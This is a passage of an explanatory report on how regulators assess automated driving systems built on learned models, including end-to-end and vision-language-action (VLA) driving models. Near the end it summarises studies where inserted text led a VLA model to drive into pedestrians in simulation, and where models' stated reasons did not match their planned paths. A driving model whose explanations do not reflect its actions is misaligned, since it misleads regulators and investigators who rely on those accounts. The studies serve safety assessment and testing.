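Consumer Reports wants reports to include the miles driven with the automated driving system engaged. It also wants to know whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain, whether a system failed, and whether a remote worker was assisting. For learned components, regulators should add the software version to this list.

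### The UN group on artificial intelligence

The forum accepted the British and German proposal in March 2025 and set up an informal group on AI. The group was to review existing standards and research, write guidance on good practice and report back. The EU's representative insisted that this should not prejudge whether binding requirements would follow.

A year later the group had not finished, and the forum revised the group's terms of reference because the one-year plan had been too ambitious. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group met in London in June 2026, narrowed its draft to driving functions and asked for another year. The group aims to submit a formal document to the forum in June 2027. No. 185 will probably have been in force for about five months by then, so the first applicants may seek approval before authorities have the guidance.

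The draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies seven risks that affect a whole system over its life, such as poor documentation, weak governance and processes that gradually drift from the company's written procedures. It also lists risks in specifying the AI's task, designing and training the model, managing data, testing, and monitoring in use. For each area, it gives example practices drawn from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, other standards and research.

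An auditor could use these illustrative practices to decide what to ask for, such as the label audit and the coverage table under data management. But the practices give no criteria for refusing approval. If two labellers disagree about 2% of pedestrians, someone still has to decide whether that is too many, and the answer depends on the failure budget.

Other text from the group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is firmer about updates. In regulated safety systems, models do not keep learning in the vehicle. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess again before sending it to vehicles under the UN's rules on software updates.

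### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the group that manufacturers operate an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in operation. Manufacturers would run it alongside the management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates that authorities already audit under UN rules. Authorities would regulate AI through the manufacturer's processes, without special technical tests for AI products or a new approval for each model update.

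GlobalAutoRegs records that, early in the UN discussions, Russia proposed treating AI as software, a design feature for which regulators should write no design requirements. The Russian expert said it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems and suggested dealing with the risks in an audit.

An audited management system would address the 2025 complaint quite directly. Auditors know how to check whether a company has a rule, follows it and keeps records. They could find that nobody had checked the labels or that a team had released a model before finishing the tests. The approach also works for any type of model, so the rules would still apply if the design changed.

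But as with AMLAS, a good process can still produce a bad classifier. The riskiest part of the proposal is how it treats updates. In the earlier example, an update left the average miss rate unchanged but introduced 15 new misses. Under the Dutch approach, the authority might not see that result before the update reached every car.

Re-approving every update would be slow and could delay repairs that make vehicles safer. As a compromise, authorities could let manufacturers release updates under an audited process, but require them to keep a comparison of the old and new versions on the same recordings. Authorities could then inspect a random sample of these comparisons and withdraw permission from a manufacturer that had overlooked cases where the new version missed something the old one detected.

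### How national and regional rules compare

The main rules outside the UN differ in how much they prescribe and in whether they bind anyone yet:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence about the ADS |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, last amended in March 2026 | Performance tests, a safety concept, audits and reports from service |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 | Compliance with a mandatory national standard |
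| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, but the full system is not yet operating | Evidence that the vehicle meets statutory safety principles |
| NHTSA guidance | Under revision; voluntary | A safety case is one of the proposed topics |

The EU had detailed requirements before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on fixed routes between hubs, or in automated car parks. It combines tests with documents from the manufacturer because the Commission considered tests alone insufficient for such complex systems. Authorities also assess whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the relevant traffic situations and whether its simulation results are credible.

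The regulation's definition of operational safety includes hazards from functional insufficiencies, such as "false/missed detection", which is the typical failure of a classifier. However, the application form uses conventional terms for the system. Its list of major components has entries for control units, sensors, actuators and maps, but none for learned models. The seven entries on the safety concept include an outline of the software architecture but do not mention training data. A manufacturer can describe its data elsewhere in the application, but nothing in these entries prompts an assessor to ask about it.

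The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Because the measure is overall, a pedestrian classifier's very good performance by day could hide a serious weakness at night. The 2022 text also suggests a non-binding limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which is one death per 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h. Showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. The figure is therefore more useful as the starting point for a failure budget.

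Approvals for whole vehicles have so far been limited to small series. An amendment reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, lifts this limit for automated valet parking and adds technical requirements for it. Valet parking is a sensible place to begin because cars move slowly in car parks, so a pedestrian the system fails to detect is less likely to be killed.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, document the system and use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties do not apply directly to vehicles covered by type approval, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. If it carried over the duty on data, authorities would have a legal basis for asking about groups of pedestrians missing from the data. They would still need technical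 criteria to decide what "sufficiently representative" means for a particular ODD.

China's standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and trucks. China told the UN working party that its national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. For example, if the driver of a Level 3 vehicle does not take over when asked, the vehicle has to be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to stop at the roadside. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle.

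An inspector can test compliance with such rules in an afternoon, and a manufacturer knows exactly what to build. The rules reduce harm once the vehicle has detected a problem, but they do not protect a pedestrian whom the classifier misses with high confidence, because nothing triggers the manoeuvre.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold safety information in certain circumstances, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. These offences matter because a regulator that sees only a company's summary of its tests has to be able to trust it. The government plans to have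 the full system running in the second half of 2027. In *UN automated driving regulation*, a lawyer's commentary, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to prepare the way for deployment in Britain.

### The United States and the unread safety case

US federal vehicle standards do not explicitly cover fully driverless systems, as *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes research on how 81 of these standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs, including problems such as how to test a vehicle without a steering wheel. The rule changes that the Department of Transportation announced in September 2025 also concern equipment such as gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lamps. Updating these standards removes obstacles for manufacturers, but it gives NHTSA no evidence about whether a vehicle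 can recognise pedestrians.

NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on a list of topics, and it will accept them for a year. The topics include safety cases, testing methods, work zones, emergency crews and compliance with different states' laws. Several cover faults that crash rates do not reveal, such as driving past a stopped school bus. But NHTSA cannot order a recall merely because a company ignores the guidance.

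Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles, replace differing state rules with a federal framework, and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Critics object that manufacturers would not have to submit the safety case routinely, so NHTSA might never read it.

Consumer Reports raised much the same concern about the GTR in its comments to NHTSA. It warned that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. It suggested that NHTSA evaluate the cases itself or require independent experts to verify them.

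Defenders of self-certification can reply that the manufacturer remains legally responsible and that NHTSA can demand documents when it investigates a defect. They can add that an agency with few specialists would gain little from hundreds of safety cases it had no time to read. If the agency accepted a case without comment, that might look like approval.

This reply is strongest for faults that show up quickly and cause little harm. It is weak for a classifier whose rare failures kill people, because the investigation would usually begin after someone had been hit. The shortage of specialists is a real problem, but it is a reason to have independent assessors read the safety case rather than to leave it unread. Manufacturers could submit the assessor's report, the list of unresolved doubts and the main miss rates, and NHTSA could request the whole case when something looked wrong.

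For now, NHTSA's main source of evidence is its order requiring companies to report certain crashes. The agency says it has asked the White House budget office to renew the order for three years in a simpler form. The simpler form is meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety.

### Aviation

Aviation authorities examine the component in much more detail than vehicle authorities do. They traditionally require evidence about how a company developed its safety-related software, with stricter requirements where a failure would be more serious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper extends this approach to machine learning under the name "learning assurance". An applicant has to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the data cover them, document the training and give evidence that the model performs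 well on new inputs. An aviation authority would therefore expect to see most of the artefacts that AMLAS produces, whereas a vehicle authority may see only an argument based on them. The approach is easier to apply to a component with a narrow task, such as the recogniser for "No Entry" signs in the NASA example, than to one that must recognise every kind of pedestrian. The concept paper is guidance, and it covers systems that assist or work with people, not fully autonomous aircraft.

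### Machinery

For industrial machines, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers from 20 January 2027 to have an independent body assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example might be a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes close and adapts to the workplace as it runs. The wording leaves room for dispute about whether the rule covers a classifier that learns before sale and never changes afterwards. For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical documents must describe, where appropriate, the system's limits, its data and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. A factory owner can fence off the robot or slow it down when people are near, so the approver can accept a less reliable classifier than would be needed on a city street.

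## What changes when one model does the whole driving task?

Most of the methods so far assume that a vehicle contains a pedestrian classifier whose output someone can score. Some newer vehicles have no such classifier and instead use an end-to-end driving model, a single learned component that turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. It replaces the chain of detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Developers typically train it on recordings of human driving and adjust the weights until its path comes close to the driver's. This training does not require pedestrian labels.

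*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that systems in which one model does the whole driving task have fewer components than a chain of modules but are hard to interpret. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said separate modules were "so much easier to debug" but that Tesla found it very difficult to write human values into code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

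Vision-language-action (VLA) models also take in and produce language. A passenger may be able to give the model an instruction, and the model may generate a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before it outputs a path.

### Who uses these models on public roads?

Wayve, whose safety case Chen and colleagues outlined, began carrying passengers in London through Uber's app on 2 September 2026. Uber (2026) says that the system uses no high-definition maps or hand-coded rules and that a licensed driver supervises each trip. Axios (2026) reports that the service started with 15 cars under London's existing ride-hailing rules. The launch therefore did not depend on Britain's unfinished rules for driverless cars.

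Tesla has also moved to an end-to-end design. *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the company launched unsupervised robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston in April. In the same month, it received Dutch approval for FSD (Supervised), which needs an attentive driver. NVIDIA supplies an end-to-end driver-assistance model for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and a conventional safety system runs in parallel.

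Waymo's design lies between a chain of components and a single model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that developers can train end to end but that also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo favours fewer, larger models but rejects a pure end-to-end design as a potential "black box". Its head of onboard software warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that rely on single models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

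### What the developer can no longer test separately

In a chain, each component passes defined data to the next. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that these fixed interfaces let developers assure each component independently. A pure end-to-end model has no such interface between the camera image and the path.

If the car does not brake for a pedestrian, the model may have failed to detect the person, predicted that the person would wait, or learned from human drivers who rarely stopped at that spot. Testers can count failures to brake, but the model doesn't output a pedestrian label for them to score. They still need labelled test scenes to know when the car should have braked.

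The developer can also no longer set a separate requirement for perception. In the earlier braking case, perception was allowed to miss one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, and planning or the brakes could fail in one more. With an end-to-end model, the developer can test only the combined limit of two failures in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that the model meets this limit takes 150,000 encounters without a failure, half as many as for perception alone. But these encounters are harder to obtain, because the whole model needs real drives or closed-loop simulation with realistic camera images, whereas recorded images are enough to test a classifier.

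A third problem is that an end-to-end model needs more retesting after an update. Even an update meant only to smooth lane changes can affect how the car responds to pedestrians, so the developer has to repeat the whole-vehicle tests for every group of pedestrians. In a chain, new planning rules leave the classifier's weights unchanged, so many of its test results remain valid.

### What remains, and what developers can add

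Developers can recover part of the lost information with an auxiliary output, an extra branch of the network that reports detected objects. They train it together with the path:

total loss = path loss + w × object loss

The number w sets how much the object reports count. Testers can score these reports like a classifier's output, but nothing in the formula makes the path depend on them. Suppose a test of 10,000 encounters gives these invented results:

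| | Car brakes in time | Car does not brake in time |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports the pedestrian | 9,960 | 15 |
| Model does not report the pedestrian | 20 | 5 |

The branch misses 25 pedestrians and the car fails to brake for 20, but only five encounters involve both failures. A developer who looked only at the detection score would overlook 15 of the 20 braking failures.

A separate safety layer can check the car's planned path. A path is a list of positions and times, so engineers can write requirements for it, for example that the car must always be able to stop before an object in its lane. Waymo has a layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The company calls this layer independent but also AI-based, so the layer needs its own evidence, as a runtime monitor does. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the driving model's object outputs support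 these checks. If the layer relies on the model's list of objects, it will miss any pedestrian the list omits. An assessor should ask which sensors, training data and outputs the layer and the model share.

Closed-loop tests remain possible because they need only the car's behaviour. Developers can also run the same crosswalk scene with and without a pedestrian. If the car brakes both times, it may be reacting to the crosswalk, and it might not brake for someone who crosses elsewhere. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) made such pairs from real recordings, using software that erases an object along with its shadows and reflections. Five people gave a sample of the edited images an average rating of 4.61 out of 5. The team discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the glow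 of an erased car's tail lights.

Limits on the whole vehicle also apply unchanged, including how often it may fail to brake, how often it may crash, and restrictions on its operational design domain (ODD). According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the British project DriveSafeAI is developing assurance methods tied to the ODD that are meant to work for both separate components and end-to-end systems.

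### A safety case for SimLingo

Models that follow instructions create a new hazard. A passenger might tell the car to reverse, and the car might obey without checking whether someone is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this hazard for SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator.

They start with a hazard analysis like that of ISO 26262, asking for each driving scenario what would happen if one of SimLingo's functions failed. They add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. The results feed into a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation:

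| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Functions | Process camera information properly; reach the destination; comment on the driving; "align the action space"; reject dangerous instructions |
| Scenarios | Intersection, lane change, U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, constant speed, slowing down, stopping, reversing |
| Top claim | SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use |
| Context | CARLA only; a camera as the sensor; other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly |
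| Lower claims | Include rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones, each divided by scenario |
| Evidence | Material from SimLingo's documentation, attached to the lowest claims |

The two claims about instructions follow reusable patterns that other developers can fill in for their own models. Yu and colleagues stress that an instruction's safety depends on context. Reversing is dangerous if a child is behind the car and harmless if the road is empty, so the car can reject the unsafe instruction only if it recognises the child. The case covers this ability with the broad claim that SimLingo processes camera information "properly". That claim sets no limit on missed pedestrians, so a tester cannot say what result would refute it.

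The reason for accepting safe instructions is also specific to the simulator. Yu and colleagues want SimLingo to reach its destination without too many penalty points. On a real road, refusing a safe instruction can itself be dangerous, for instance if a passenger has seen a cyclist and asks the car to stop.

Yu and colleagues leave several subjects to future work, including ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, conflicting sensor data, uncertainty, and other driving models. The omission of ambiguous instructions is a serious gap, because "keep going" at a yellow light can be safe or dangerous. The study offers a way to organise an argument about instructions but does not establish that SimLingo would be safe in a real car.

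### Can a model's stated reasons serve as evidence?

A developer might take a model's words "slowing for a pedestrian" as evidence that it recognised the person. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. They argue that agreement between text and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The model could produce the text and the action separately from the same image.

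*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found this pattern in ORION, a research model. In the CARLA simulator, ORION's text and actions agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The team then replaced the text, left the images unchanged, and found that the text affected ORION's planned path but its meaning did not. A text that had accompanied braking shortened the path in 82% of time steps, and the same words in random order did so in 81%. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened the path by almost twice as much.

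NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 behaved differently. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead made the vehicle travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Because the text affects how the vehicle drives, it is more informative, but also more dangerous when it is wrong. When the team kept inserting text saying the road was clear, the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the centre in three of four. Without the inserted text, it had always stopped. The text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues caution that Alpamayo learned from real images, so it may depend more on text in a simulator than on a real road.

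Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo on real recordings and found a weaker effect. Changing the meaning of the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by at most 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. They also checked whether a path ended on the side that the model's text had announced:

| Model | Scenes with "left" or "right" in the text | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first data set | 202 | 187 (93%) |
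| AutoVLA, second data set | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. This result may overstate the disagreement between their text and their paths, because the examples in the paper are small nudges around obstacles, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up further right. AutoVLA's high score doesn't prove faithfulness either, because its path changed more when the team deleted the text than when they changed its meaning.

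The text was a more reliable sign of what the models registered. After the team erased an object, the new text no longer referred to it as present, although the path did not always match the text. In the Uber study, however, ORION's text mentioned a pedestrian standing or walking in the car's lane only 25% of the time when the pedestrian was 10 to 20 metres away.

Training can make the text more consistent. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model when its scene description, reasons and path fitted together. The model's consistency score was 4% higher than with training for agreement between text and action, and 18% higher than with training for accurate paths alone. They acknowledge that even fully consistent text may have had no influence on the path.

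Developers can use such texts to find scenes worth examining. A regulator should not accept them as an account of why a car acted unless the manufacturer has shown, for that software version, that changing a text's meaning changes the car's path. If it does, false sentences are a hazard, and the safety case needs to limit how often they occur.

### Japan's proposal at the UN

In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group on automated driving to consider how its rules should treat end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan sees benefits in the systems' flexible responses to traffic and in their lower costs, which come from depending less on detailed maps. It is concerned that outsiders have limited insight into the systems' decisions, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

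The proposal has three steps:

1. Identify the key issues with end-to-end driving.
2. Discuss and organise them, including possible requirements specific to these systems.
3. Consider concrete amendments based on the conclusions.

The Tempe investigation shows why the last concern matters, because the NTSB relied on a record of labels and predicted paths. A pure end-to-end model would leave no such record. Investigators could rerun the model on altered images, but even repeating the original run exactly may be difficult. Alpamayo, for example, generates paths from random starting numbers, so a rerun on the same images can produce a different path unless someone saved the original numbers.

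The opposing view is that rules based on vehicle behaviour already cover these systems. The collision rule in Regulation No. 185, for example, applies whether or not a system contains a classifier. The terms of reference for the next phase of the UN work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, call for proposals that are "performance based and technology neutral". A special category for them would also be hard to define. Waymo trains its model end to end but keeps object outputs, and another manufacturer could add a similar output just to avoid stricter rules.

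This view is convincing about what the vehicle must achieve, but it doesn't explain how an authority can check for rare failures without results for separate components. Regulators could partly address this with rules that apply to any design. They could require every manufacturer to be able to reproduce a recorded decision, and to show after each update which encounters the new version handles worse. These requirements would matter most for end-to-end models.

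The UN AI group's draft guidance lists end-to-end systems as a use of AI and "blackbox behaviour" as a risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs. End-to-end AI is also on the work list for the next phase of the automated driving rules, which begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. Authorities may therefore have to assess end-to-end systems under No. 185 for about two years before the regulation contains provisions written for such systems.
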